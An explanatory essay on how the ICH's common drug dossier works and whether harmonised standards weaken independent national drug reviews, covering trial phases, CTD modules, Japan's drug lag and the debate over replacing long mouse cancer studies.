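# Common drug dossiers and the independence of national drug reviews

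## How drug approval works and what the common dossier contains

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first get approval from a government regulator, and most countries have their own. The company, called the sponsor, develops the drug, runs its trials and submits the full set of documents and data as a dossier. Regulators judge this evidence and rarely test a drug themselves. Since 1990 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry associations write technical guidelines together, has made national testing requirements more alike. Since the early 2000s sponsors have also arranged their dossiers in a shared format, the Common Technical Document (CTD). A sponsor can therefore send largely the same dossier to regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan and many smaller markets.

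Five or ten agencies may review a drug using the same company's file, so their reviews may all rest on one body of evidence. How many independent reviews the drug gets depends on how much of a review is determined by the file and how much by each agency's reading of it. That in turn depends on what happens to the drug before a regulator opens the dossier.

### From the laboratory to the application

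Work on a drug starts with a compound that looks useful in the laboratory. The sponsor's chemists learn to make it reliably. The sponsor's toxicologists test the compound in cells and animals to find out how the body absorbs and clears it, which organs it damages and at what dose, and whether it harms DNA or unborn young. The sponsor uses these results to choose a starting dose for people and list the dangers to watch for. In the United States, the sponsor then sends an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. Other countries ask for similar clearance, and ethics committees also review the trial plan.

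Human testing usually runs through three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much of it people tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, giving a first indication of whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 trials enrol several hundred to several thousand patients, and researchers normally assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The pivotal trials are those a regulator cites as the main basis for approval, commonly one or two from phase 3. The phases are a convention, and sponsors sometimes merge them. Regulators have approved some drugs for cancer and rare diseases on phase 2 results.

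J. John Lee's *What Is Past Is Prologue* (2005), a legal study of drug harmonisation, cites a US industry association's estimate that of every 5,000 medicines companies test, five reach clinical trials and one wins approval. Lee also cites the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who put the average at 52 months of preclinical work and about 90 months from the first human trial to approval, nearly twelve years in all. The figures are old, and the 5,000-to-one estimate comes from an industry that was pressing for lighter regulation at the time. The pattern still matters for independence because most candidates are dropped before any regulator sees an application, in many cases, as Lee notes, because the sponsor thinks refusal too likely to justify the cost of applying. When a sponsor does apply, it has already chosen the patients, the comparison treatment, the measure of success and the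 length of follow-up, often after taking regulators' advice. A reviewer who doubts one of those choices can refuse the drug or ask for another trial, but cannot change how the first one was run.

Comparisons of drug reviews often cover five regulators, which are organised differently. The FDA employs its own physicians, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists, and makes the approval decision itself. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the work of national agencies. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members come from those agencies, appoints two members to lead each assessment and then gives an opinion. The European Commission grants the authorisation, which applies across the EU. At its September 2026 meeting, the committee recommended 12 new medicines and new uses for another 11, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for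 Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026). In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews drugs and the health ministry approves them. Health Canada and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) can each run a full review, though they serve much smaller markets.

A standard review takes about a year. The FDA aims to finish within ten months of accepting a new drug's application for filing. The EMA's committee has 210 days, with the clock stopped while the sponsor answers questions. European procedure is about to change. EMA (2026) welcomed the publication of new EU pharmaceutical legislation on 3 December, and the Commission's 2023 proposal for that legislation would have cut the 210 days to 180. During a review, the agency's staff send the sponsor lists of questions, inspectors may visit factories and trial sites, and outside advisers sometimes give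 their opinions. Each agency adds something of its own to the file, though most of the answers to its questions also come from the sponsor.

### Separate national rules and the founding of ICH

Many countries tightened drug review in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Each country wrote its own list of required tests, so by the 1980s a company that sold in several markets had to satisfy several lists. The lists included stability testing, in which a manufacturer stores batches of a drug at set temperatures and humidities and measures how they decay. According to ICH's 30th anniversary publication (2021), companies had to run many stability studies to meet the expectations of each market, and this was the most urgent topic when ICH began its work. Regulators' rules on testing drugs for harm to reproduction also differed.

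Until 1985, Lee recounts, the FDA did not approve drugs solely on the strength of trials outside the United States. A rule it published in February of that year allowed it to do so if the data applied to the US population and US medical practice, the investigators were of recognised competence, and the FDA could satisfy itself that the data were valid, by inspection if necessary. From then on, one set of trials could in principle serve every major market, but only if the agencies wanted the same things from a trial.

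European governments had begun to align their own drug requirements in the 1970s, which gave ICH a model. Plans for ICH took shape in 1989 at a conference of drug regulators that the World Health Organization (WHO) organised in Paris. Six parties founded it in Brussels in April 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. Three were public authorities, namely the European Commission, the FDA and Japan's health ministry. The other three were the associations of research-based drug companies in the same regions, now called EFPIA in Europe, PhRMA in the United States and JPMA in Japan. WHO, Canada and Switzerland attended as observers, with Switzerland representing the European Free Trade Association. Regulators and the industry they regulate have worked together in ICH from the start, and critics have long disputed the influence of this arrangement on the guidelines.

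Two reforms changed the balance of power within ICH. In 2012 the steering committee agreed to give regulators the final say in adopting guidelines. In October 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law, changed "Conference" to "Council" in its name and created an Assembly of all members as its main decision-making body. The second reform also allowed regulators outside the founding regions to join. ICH grew from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 18 members and 33 observers by June 2021. Twelve of those 18 members were regulators, including the authorities of China, Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and six were industry associations. Australia's TGA was an observer in 2021. No patient organisation was a member, although international ones could apply to observe.

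The Nigerian and South African regulators joined ICH as members in November 2025, and by June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, on that month's assembly in Rio de Janeiro. The newest observers were Pakistan and New Zealand.

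Membership numbers overstate how evenly ICH members share the drafting work. In May 2021, about 759 experts sat in 34 working groups. ICH reports that 58 per cent of them came from the founding and standing members (the original six parties plus Canada and Switzerland).

### What the guidelines cover and who adopts them

ICH sorts its guidelines into four families. Quality guidelines (Q) deal with manufacture, purity and shelf life; Q7, for example, sets out good manufacturing practice for active ingredients. Safety guidelines (S) cover laboratory and animal studies, such as tests for cancer risk. Side effects in trial patients fall under the Efficacy guidelines (E) instead, along with the design, conduct and reporting of trials. The best-known Efficacy guideline, E6, Good Clinical Practice, has defined the duties of sponsors, investigators and ethics boards since 1996. Multidisciplinary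 guidelines (M) cover topics that cut across the other three families, and include the CTD itself (M4) and MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms (M1). In mid-2021 ICH had 67 finished guidelines, 24 of them on quality, 21 on efficacy, 15 on safety and 7 multidisciplinary.

In 2017, ICH adopted E17, an efficacy guideline on how to plan a multi-regional clinical trial, which recruits patients in several parts of the world under one plan. ICH's stated aim was to make such trials acceptable in submissions everywhere. When a sponsor follows E17, regulators on different continents may review the same pivotal trial, with the same patients.

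Any member or observer, including industry associations, can propose a topic for a new guideline. The Assembly decides by consensus which proposals to take up. If consensus fails, only the regulators may vote, but up to 2021 the Assembly had never needed a vote to start a topic. A working group then takes the topic through five steps.

| Step | What happens | Industry's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
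| 1 | A working group drafts a technical document and reaches consensus on it | Industry experts draft alongside regulators' experts | The group's topic leads, who sign the text off |
| 2a | All ICH members seek consensus on the document | Industry members join the consensus | Regulators and industry together |
| 2b | Regulators adopt the document as a draft guideline | None | Regulators only |
| 3 | Regulators consult the public in their own territories, and the working group goes through the comments | Companies send comments, and industry experts discuss them in the group | No adoption at this step |
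| 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | None | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each regulator brings the guideline into its own rules | Companies and their associations help with training and report on how regulators apply the text | Each regulator for itself |

Regulators hold the formal power at both points of adoption, but industry has helped write the text and has already agreed to it at Step 2a. How much this matters depends on how often regulators would have written something stricter without company experts involved, which the procedure does not record.

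A finished ICH guideline has no legal force of its own. ICH cannot fine a company or overrule a regulator, so a guideline takes effect in a country only when that country's authority adopts it, and in the form that national law provides. The FDA issues ICH texts as guidance to industry, according to its note in the US edition of ICH's *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025). Such guidance is not binding under US law, so a sponsor may take another approach if it can show that the approach meets the statute. Australia adopts guidelines from several sources. RAPS's *TGA adopts 23 international scientific guidelines*, a notice from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a single batch that drew on the EMA, ICH and the FDA.

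ICH guidelines have no legal force, but regulatory members commit to implementing them under ICH's articles of association. ICH expects applicants for membership to have already implemented Q1 on stability, Q7 on manufacture and E6 on clinical practice. New members should implement five more guidelines, including the CTD, within five years of joining, and the rest as soon as possible.

ICH also hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research organisation, to survey regulators and about 30 companies on how faithfully each authority applies ICH guidelines. Under the survey's definition, a regulator adequately implements a guideline if it adopts the text unmodified or if its modifications are justified, which ICH takes to mean that they do not increase the regulatory burden. By that measure, a country that adds its own test to the common list does worse than one that adds nothing,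 however useful the test is.

### The five modules

Before the CTD, a sponsor had to present the same studies differently in each region. The United States required a New Drug Application, Europe required a file with signed expert reports, and Japan required a file built around a long summary, the *Gaiyo*. ICH's parties agreed on the common format in San Diego in November 2000. The EU and Japan made it compulsory for new drugs in July 2003. The FDA strongly recommended it from the same month and in effect required it from May 2017, when the electronic version became compulsory for new drug applications.

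The format has five modules. Module 1 is regional and not formally part of the common document. It contains application forms, certificates, local legal declarations and the proposed label, which doctors and patients read to learn what the drug is for and how to use it. Each regulator specifies these contents, and the sponsor prepares a new Module 1 for each market. Modules 2 to 5 have the same structure everywhere.

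Module 2 contains the summaries. Quality has one overall summary, while the animal studies and the human trials each have two documents: a factual summary with tables, and a shorter overview in which the sponsor interprets the findings. Under the M4 guideline, the clinical overview is about 30 pages long, while the clinical summary can run from 50 to 400. In the overview, the sponsor defends its choice of trial design, explains awkward results and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. Regulators already have this assessment when they begin weighing the benefits and risks themselves.

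Module 3 covers quality: the structure of the active ingredient, the manufacturing process, the limits on impurities, the tests on each batch and the stability data. The sponsor's manufacturing and analytical staff write it, often with material from contract manufacturers. Module 4 contains the full reports of laboratory and animal studies. Toxicologists at the sponsor or a contract laboratory write them, and the sponsor pays in either case. Module 5 contains the reports of the human trials. Hospital doctors treat the patients and record what happens to them, but the sponsor, or a research firm it hires, assembles the database, runs the analysis and writes the clinical study report. The report and its appendices can fill thousands of pages.

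Tracing one observation through the file helps show how these layers relate. Suppose a patient in a phase 3 trial complains of dizziness.

1. The doctor enters the complaint on a case report form, with a date, a grade of severity and an opinion on whether the drug caused it.
2. The sponsor's staff translate the doctor's words into a MedDRA term and store the record in the trial database. It is now part of the patient-level data, the records of individual participants.
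3. The study report in Module 5 gives the number of patients with dizziness in each arm of the trial.
4. The clinical summary in Module 2 combines that number with those from other trials.
5. The clinical overview, also in Module 2, contains the sponsor's argument on whether the pattern matters.
6. The draft label in Module 1 either lists dizziness as a side effect or leaves it out.

The sponsor makes most of the choices at each stage, such as which term fits a complaint, which patients to count in the analysis and which trials to pool. Reviewers work in the opposite direction, starting from the overview and checking the underlying detail where something looks odd. Agencies that receive the same five modules may have different means of checking them. The FDA and the PMDA require sponsors to submit electronic datasets of individual patients, so their statisticians can repeat an analysis or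 try another one. The EMA has traditionally worked from the study reports and began a pilot with patient-level data only in 2022.

The M4 guideline sets out where information goes in the dossier, while other guidelines and national law determine which studies a sponsor must run. The common modules can vary somewhat between markets. Module 3 has a section for regional information, the FDA expects integrated analyses of effectiveness and safety across trials, and a sponsor that files in one country a year after another may have newer results to include. These differences are minor, and the pivotal trials, the animal studies and the sponsor's account of them normally go to all the agencies. Toshiyoshi Tominaga, a former vice-chair of the ICH Assembly, presents this as an achievement, writing in ICH's anniversary publication that "a single data set made to the guidelines" can earn a drug authorisation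 from multiple authorities.

### Revisions under way in 2026

ICH is now rewriting the quality part of the format, the first revision on this scale since the CTD began. Its Assembly endorsed a draft, M4Q(R2), in Madrid in May 2025. *ICH M4Q Guideline Updated* reproduces the contents list, which shows a much fuller quality section in Module 2, with separate chapters for core quality information, for the development history and the justification of the sponsor's choices, and for changes over the product's lifetime. Module 3 becomes a "body of data" behind it. If the final version keeps this plan, quality reviewers will probably spend more time with the sponsor's organised account and turn to the underlying data for particular points, as clinical reviewers already do. Companies commented at length on the draft. The comments from the public consultation fill 145 pages, and the working group was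 reviewing them at Step 3 in February 2026, when *ICH M4Q(R2): List of comments published* (2026) reported their release.

Another new guideline, M11, extends harmonisation to trial protocols, which come earlier in a drug's life. A protocol is the plan a sponsor writes before the first patient enrols, and it sets out who may take part, what they receive, what the researchers measure and how they will analyse it. Sponsors used to lay out protocols as they liked. The Assembly adopted M11 in Singapore in November 2025, and RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025), a notice from an association of quality professionals, describes it as a harmonised electronic template for protocols. The template standardises the layout but leaves the scientific choices to the sponsor. With M11 in use, a regulator or ethics committee can find the same item in the same place in every protocol, and computers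 can pass the content from one system to another.

The Assembly in Rio de Janeiro adopted an annex to E6, the guideline on Good Clinical Practice, that covers unconventional trials, such as those that take place partly in patients' homes or use data from routine care.

The most recent ICH assembly met in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. Its main published result was the adoption of a new Q1 guideline on stability testing, the subject ICH started with in 1990. The new text merges separate stability guidelines that had accumulated since then. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), the final version appeared on 26 November with several changes from the April 2025 draft, and regulators can now implement it. They will do so one by one, at Step 5, so for a time sponsors will face the old text in some countries and the new one in others.

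### Harmonisation, reliance and recognition

Harmonisation, the subject so far, means regulators agree on the tests, data and format they require, while each still decides for itself. People also often use the word for two other forms of cooperation, which affect independence in different ways. Reliance means a regulator gives weight to another's assessment but still makes its own decision. Recognition means a regulator accepts another's decision in place of its own assessment.

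Suppose the FDA has approved a drug and its sponsor now applies in Canada. Under harmonisation alone, Health Canada receives the same evidence in the familiar format and reviews all of it independently. Under reliance, its staff would also read the FDA's review and might check only the parts that seemed doubtful or specific to Canada, so the two countries would share part of the review, but Health Canada would still make the decision and be accountable for it. Under recognition, Canada would accept the FDA's approval, and there would be only one review. Joint reviews, in which several agencies divide a dossier among themselves, work much like reliance, since each agency depends on its partners' reviews of some sections.

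Older writing does not always distinguish the terms. Lee defines mutual recognition as approval based primarily on another country's positive assessment, without a full-scale independent one. "Mutual" means that each country recognises the other's decisions, but a small country can also recognise a large one's decisions without the large one doing the same. Recognition is routine within the EU, where a drug that one member state has authorised can enter others through a mutual recognition procedure.

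ICH membership commits a regulator to harmonisation, but not to recognition or reliance. Yet people close to ICH have often seen the three as stages of one process. Lee, writing in 2005, thought recognition was vital to the success of harmonisation, mainly because the industry wanted recognition. In ICH's anniversary publication, Patricia Oliveira Pereira Tagliari, a former representative of the Brazilian regulator, expects discussions of reliance to follow naturally once members have harmonised their requirements. A common dossier does make both recognition and reliance easier, since a regulator can follow another's assessment far more readily when both have the same documents.

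## The case for common standards and a common dossier

The first argument for a common dossier is that fewer people have to take part in trials. Suppose a trial needs 900 patients to show whether a heart drug works, and three countries each insist on their own trial. The sponsor must then recruit 2,700 patients. If half of them take a placebo, 1,350 people go without the drug instead of 450. If the trials run one after another, patients in the last one take part in an experiment whose result doctors elsewhere already know, while everyone else in that country waits for it to finish. A common dossier also reduces the need to repeat animal tests. A standard cancer study in rats uses at least 400 animals, and repeating it to meet a second country's rules kills as many again, usually without teaching the sponsor's toxicologists anything new. ICH's stated aims include preventing unnecessary duplication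 of clinical trials and reducing animal testing without compromising safety or effectiveness.

Industry also argues that differing standards add time and expense to drug development. At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), Peter Honig, then a global vice president at AstraZeneca, said that harmonised standards would mean fewer trials and faster access for patients, and might lower development costs, which could lower prices. Lee accepts much of this reasoning but finds a commercial interest behind each part of it. A sponsor often holds its patent before it applies for approval, so in every market it loses a day of protected sales for each day it waits. That interest explains why companies push for harmonisation, but it doesn't make their argument wrong, because patients benefit from avoiding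 pointless trials even if companies profit too.

The shared format also means that a reviewer who has worked through one CTD knows where to find the liver results in the next, whichever company wrote it. Reviewers in Ottawa and Washington can discuss those results while looking at the same table. This could make reviews better as well as faster, because an agency that spots a problem can show another exactly where to look.

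Small agencies may gain most. An authority with a few dozen staff can't write its own rules on cancer testing or trial statistics, but it can adopt ICH's. ICH's anniversary publication argues that even a regulator unable to apply a guideline in full will improve by working towards it. There is some support for this from Africa, where three regional groups of regulators assess medicines together. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* reports that regulators in all three groups said training had improved their assessors' work, whatever the size of the country. Companies applying to these groups prepare one set of Modules 2 to 5 for several countries and answer one list of questions. But only the East African group thought approvals had become faster. These are the participants' own opinions, and the groups share reviews as well as standards,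 so the benefits don't all come from harmonisation.

### How E5 and E17 replaced separate national trials

One set of trials can serve many countries only if the results hold for patients in all of them. Japanese regulators had reasons to doubt that foreign results would hold in Japan. Pharma Focus Asia's *Global Clinical Development* gives two examples of drugs that caused side effects more often in Japan than in Europe or the United States: leflunomide, an arthritis drug that can inflame the lungs, and irinotecan, a cancer drug that can cause severe diarrhoea.

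ICH's E5 guideline, adopted in 1998, gives regulators a way to decide when they can carry foreign results over. It sorts the possible causes of a difference into intrinsic factors, such as genes and body weight, and extrinsic ones, such as diet and medical practice. A regulator then works through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards for design, conduct and choice of endpoint.
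2. It considers whether the drug is likely to be sensitive to ethnic factors. A drug with a wide margin between the effective and the harmful dose is a safer bet than one that the body clears through a single enzyme whose activity varies between populations.
3. If doubt remains, it asks the sponsor for a bridging study, a smaller trial in local patients or volunteers. The study may simply measure drug levels in the blood, or it may compare several doses with a placebo.
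4. If the local results resemble the foreign ones, the regulator accepts the large foreign trials as evidence for its own population. If they differ, it can ask for another dose or a full local trial.

E5 spares the sponsor a large repeat trial, but approval can still be delayed because sponsors often start the bridging study only after the foreign trials have gone well. In 2006, ICH added questions and answers to E5 that allowed a multi-regional trial to replace the separate bridging study. Under E17, the later guideline on such trials, statisticians estimate the drug's effect from all the patients together and then check whether the results look consistent across regions. No region has to prove the effect by itself, and the sponsor can pool regions whose patients are alike in the ways that matter for the drug.

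The difficult part is setting the number of local patients. Japan's 2007 guidance, issued ten years before E17, recommends recruiting enough Japanese patients to give at least an 80 per cent chance of one of two results: an effect in Japan at least half as large as in the whole trial, or an effect in the same direction in every region. If the drug works equally well everywhere and the trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting its overall effect, the half-the-effect rule requires about 22 per cent of the patients to be Japanese. If five countries applied the same rule, they would together need more patients than the whole trial has. At the workshop, Honig said of national quotas that "sometimes they add up to more than 100 percent". E17 avoids this problem by pooling similar regions.

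The saving makes Japan's review less independent, because a Japanese group of that size can reveal a large local difference but is a much weaker check than a separate Japanese trial would be.

Some regulators still require separate local studies. China requires a bridging study for many medicines that sponsors have already tested abroad, and Taiwan has similar provisions, according to *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*. Japan has loosened a related rule and now lets Japanese patients join a multi-regional trial without an earlier phase 1 study in Japan if the drug meets a serious unmet need or the risk to them looks acceptable.

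### Japan's drug lag

Drug lag is the delay between a medicine's approval abroad and its approval at home. It arises partly because sponsors file late and partly because the agency takes longer over its review. Common standards should mainly shorten the filing delay, since a sponsor that can reuse foreign trials has less to do before it applies. Extra reviewers and deadlines should mainly shorten the review. Japan has published enough about both for a rough comparison.

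In the mid-2000s, new drugs reached Japan much later than they reached the United States. *Efforts on the Japanese side* (Yasuda 2016), a PMDA presentation, cites an estimate that, among the world's 100 best-selling products, those sold in Japan had arrived there an average of 1,417 days after their first launch anywhere, compared with 505 days for those sold in the United States, a gap of about two and a half years. Another estimate puts Japan's lag behind the United States at 2.4 years in 2006 and 1.1 years in 2010.

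The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, attributes Japan's shorter lag to a combination of measures, including international cooperation. The PMDA hired more staff, Japan introduced a premium for innovation, and a committee looked for drugs approved elsewhere that deserved fast-tracking in Japan. In 2008 the PMDA agreed to consider global trial data in all applications if the safety studies included Japanese patients. The Medicine Maker also cites earlier advice to sponsors, which began in 2011, and a 2012 agreement with the EU on manufacturing standards, but both came too late to explain a fall in the lag that had happened by 2010.

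Staffing explains much of that fall. The PMDA described its review staff as weak compared with those in Europe and the United States. According to Yasuda's figures, the agency grew from 319 people in April 2006 to 605 in April 2010, and sponsors' fees paid for much of the expansion. The agency also had a target for fiscal year 2010 of completing a standard new drug review within 16 months, including the time sponsors took to answer questions. The median was 14.7 months, according to the PMDA's annual report for the following year. Sponsors took 6.4 months of that, longer than the five months planned for them, so the agency must have taken less time than planned for its own part.

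Surveys of Japanese approvals also suggest that review times changed more than development times. *Clinical Development and Review Times of New Drugs in Japan* (Ishibashi and Ono, 2009) gives medians of 44.6 months for clinical development and 19.0 months for review in 2008. A later survey in Japanese, *日本における新薬の臨床開発と承認審査の実績 2000~2011年承認品目*, gives 42.2 and 10.1 months for drugs approved in 2011. Review time had almost halved in three years, while development time had barely changed. PharmAsia News' *PMDA Cuts Review Lag With West In Half* similarly reported that, two years into the agency's plan, the review lag had halved but the lag in applications had not improved.

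Ishibashi and Ono found that sponsors were using more foreign data in Japanese applications and that it helped shorten clinical development. Rules such as E5 probably contributed to that over the longer run. But the rapid improvement between 2006 and 2010 seems to have come mostly from having more reviewers working to targets.

The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. In *Evolving Landscape of New Drug Approval in Japan* (2021), Tanaka, Idei and colleagues, all PMDA staff, studied 400 new drugs that Japan approved from 2008 to 2019. They measured the time from a drug's first approval anywhere in the world to its approval in Japan, counting the 80 drugs that Japan approved first as zero. The median was 4.3 years in 2008–2011, when the other estimate was falling towards one year, and 1.3 years in 2016–2019. Without the 45 drugs that only Japan had approved, it fell from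 4.7 to 2.2 years. They attribute a peak around 2011 and 2012 to a programme that brought in drugs other countries had approved long before. Clearing such a backlog raises the median lag even though patients are better off. They suggest that shorter reviews and a large increase in reviewers caused the later fall, but give no staffing data to test this.

The best evidence that harmonisation itself contributes to faster approval comes from multi-regional trials. Among 80 first-in-class drugs that Japan approved between fiscal years 2009 and 2019, excluding those a government committee had asked companies to develop, drugs tested in multi-regional trials were approved a median of 155 days after the United States approved them, compared with 1,227 days for the others. After adjusting for the type of drug, its country of origin, expected sales and priority review, the difference was still roughly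 820 days, with a margin of error from about 270 to 1,380 days.

But companies choose which drugs to test this way, and they may pick the ones they already plan to launch everywhere. In a separate comparison of 174 approvals, drugs with local Japanese trials were 4.9 years further behind at the start of development than drugs with multi-regional trials, but only 3.2 years further behind at approval. Much of the gap therefore came from late starts. Harmonised rules may have encouraged some companies to start earlier, since joining a global trial is worthwhile only if Japan will accept the results, but it's impossible to tell from these figures how many did.

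A shorter lag can also hide drugs that are never approved. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* compares American and Japanese approvals of cancer drugs for children. Among those that Japan eventually approved, the median delay fell from 48.9 months before 2017 to 21.1 months afterwards. Yet many drugs in the later group had no Japanese approval, and few gained one after the first two years. The problem extends beyond children's cancer. According to *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products*, 86 products on sale in both the United States and the EU had not entered development in Japan as of March 2023. Of these, 72 came from young biotechnology companies or were for rare diseases or children. A common dossier makes a Japanese application cheaper for such companies, but they may still not think it worthwhile.

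### Measurements from other countries

In *Harmonizing health* (2025), Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues make the most direct attempt to measure the effect of ICH itself. They work for the drug company Sanofi and for the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which ICH hired for its own survey. Using data from 14 multinational companies, they measured the time between a new drug's first approval anywhere and its submission in ten markets in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. They compared the median time before each regulator became an ICH member or observer with the median in 2022.

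| Market | Change in median filing delay |
|---|---|
| China | 622 days shorter |
| Brazil | 289 days shorter |
| Indonesia | 279 days shorter |
| Taiwan | 73 days shorter |
| Saudi Arabia | 71 days shorter |
| South Korea | 63 per cent longer |

The delay also grew in some of the remaining markets, generally by 15 per cent or less. The study measures the right thing, since common standards should shorten filing delays. But it has no comparison group of countries that stayed outside ICH, and other things changed at the same time. China, which had the largest fall, was overhauling its whole system. *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* describes faster reviews alongside wider acceptance of foreign trial data. Accepting foreign data is close to what ICH asks for, so harmonisation may explain part of the fall, but the before-and-after figures can't show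 how much. Dangy-Caye and colleagues note that companies' commercial priorities affect when they file, and that countries can interpret the same guideline differently and so bring back local requirements.

Common modules make it possible to file everywhere at once, but companies still tend to go to the largest markets first. Canada and Switzerland have accepted the CTD for about two decades, yet in 2022 companies filed with Health Canada 205 days after their first application elsewhere and with Switzerland's regulator after 270 days. The delay was 229 days for Australia's TGA, but only 66 for the EMA and 71 for the PMDA. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, which reports these figures, identifies late filing rather than slow review as the main reason many countries approve drugs later.

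The US experience is a further reason for caution about review times. A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge sponsors fees, hire reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines. Its reviews became much faster during the 1990s, before sponsors began using the CTD. A comparison of review times before ICH with those of today therefore also includes the effect of fees and deadlines.

There is less evidence on duplicated testing. In Japan, *Trends in good laboratory practice studies submitted for the marketing authorization* examined 65 applications from fiscal year 2023. Nine reached the PMDA more than five years after the sponsor had filed in the United States or the EU, and most of their laboratory safety studies were over ten years old. Sponsors had done all of those studies abroad and repeated none in Japan. ICH wanted this outcome, but it doesn't show how many extra studies Japan would have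 required without ICH, or how many animals those studies would have used.

In ICH's anniversary publication, contributors claim other savings from harmonisation. They say it eliminates duplicate country-by-country studies, frees resources and helps to lower prices, but their essays give no figures for any of these effects, or for the hours a reviewer saves by knowing where to look in a CTD. The claim about duplicate studies is easy to believe, because a sponsor that runs one trial instead of three enrols fewer patients. Lower prices are much more doubtful, since a company with a patent has no need to pass its savings on. One contributor calls for a research fund to study the guidelines' impact, so that ICH could rely less on expert opinion and more on evidence.

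### Shared evidence and separate decisions

Defenders also argue that reviews can remain independent because harmonisation fixes what the sponsor submits, while each authority still decides how to judge it. A regulator can accept the common format and still find the main trial unconvincing, or ask for a bridging study that another agency thought unnecessary. It can also approve the drug for a narrower group of patients, or refuse it.

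Hubert Leufkens, then chair of the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that neighbouring countries reach different decisions even with the same legal framework and data, because some regulators are more averse to risk than others. He cited the cancer drug Avastin. The FDA withdrew its approval of the drug for advanced breast cancer after further evidence showed that it did not lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life, while regulators elsewhere kept it on the market for the same use. Leufkens worried that such splits could erode public trust. Defenders of the common dossier also see them as a sign that regulators who receive the same evidence still make their own decisions.

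## The case that harmonisation lowered standards and weakened independent checks

Critics of ICH argue that regulators lowered their safety standards to agree on common ones. They also argue that common standards, whether high or low, leave countries less able to catch one another's mistakes. Both arguments weaken the defence that each authority still judges the evidence for itself, because an authority can judge only the evidence that sponsors collect, and the common rules largely determine what they collect.

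The first charge comes mainly from John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and his colleague Tim Reed. They used interviews and documents to study four areas of ICH's work: how companies report adverse reactions, how many patients take a drug before approval, how companies test drugs for cancer risk, and how long toxicity studies in animals last. In 2001 they concluded that ICH had "consistently failed to take opportunities to harmonise regulatory standards upwards" and had concentrated on lowering them (quoted in Lexchin 2011, *Who's Calling the Tune*).

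ICH generally asks for rapid reports of adverse reactions only if they are both serious and unexpected. Lexchin objects that slow reporting of other reactions can hide a danger that nobody at first blames on the drug, citing the suicide risk with some antidepressants and the heart risk with the painkiller Vioxx. ICH's rule has a practical defence, since a regulator that receives a report of every expected headache within days may take longer to find the reports that matter. The two areas that involve animal tests are easier to judge, because regulators published some of their reasoning and one of the negotiators later described the talks.

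### Cancer tests in rats and mice

Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer, so regulators rely on animal studies. By the late 1970s, authorities in North America, Western Europe and Japan all expected long-term studies in both rats and mice, according to *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* (Abraham and Ballinger, 2012). Each study lasts 18 to 24 months, most of the animal's life. Quick laboratory tests can find drugs that damage DNA, but the long studies were the main way to find drugs that cause cancer by other means.

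At ICH, the industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study, arguing that mouse tumours revealed little about human risk and seldom affected a decision. The FDA disagreed. Joseph Contrera, one of its negotiators, recalls the dispute in an NIH oral history interview, *Dr. Joseph Contrera* (2003). ICH worked to deadlines, and a proposal went through unless its opponents found a compelling argument against it in time, so in practice anyone who wanted to keep a test had to prove its worth.

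FDA staff searched about 20 years of files that nobody had analysed for drugs whose mouse results had made a difference. They found some, but Contrera thought a stronger argument was that the chemicals most likely to endanger people are those that cause tumours in more than one species, which a regulator can't identify by testing only one.

The two sides compromised in 1997. A sponsor could now run one long-term study in rats and replace the long mouse study with a shorter test, typically six months in genetically engineered mice. These mice have either an added gene associated with cancer or a missing gene that suppresses tumours. They are already part of the way towards cancer, so a carcinogenic drug should give them tumours within months. The rat study plus a six-month mouse study later became the most common way to meet the FDA's requirement, according to *Rationale and Roadmap for Developing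 Panels of Hotspot Cancer Driver Gene Mutations*.

Abraham and Ballinger object that ICH approved the new tests before anyone had shown that they could reliably detect carcinogens. Industry ran the validation afterwards. Thirty companies provided the core funding for the $35 million programme, and industry scientists held all nine seats on its steering committee. Only six of the 21 compounds tested were human carcinogens, so the selection was better for finding false alarms, which companies feared, than missed carcinogens.

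Of 32 tests of the six carcinogens in the engineered mice, 17 (53 per cent) correctly detected the carcinogen, nine missed it and six were inconclusive. The tests were much better at clearing compounds that do not cause tumours in people. They correctly cleared 82 per cent of those that cause tumours in rodents and all of those that do not.

The 53 per cent figure covers the engineered mice alone, but the ICH rule pairs them with a long rat study. Abraham and Ballinger report that a US government institute, where scientists had developed many of these mice, found that the short tests alone missed more human carcinogens than the old pair of long studies did. Adding a long rat study improved the results. Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity still concluded that none of the engineered mice could suitably replace the long mouse study, but the FDA and the EMA accepted them.

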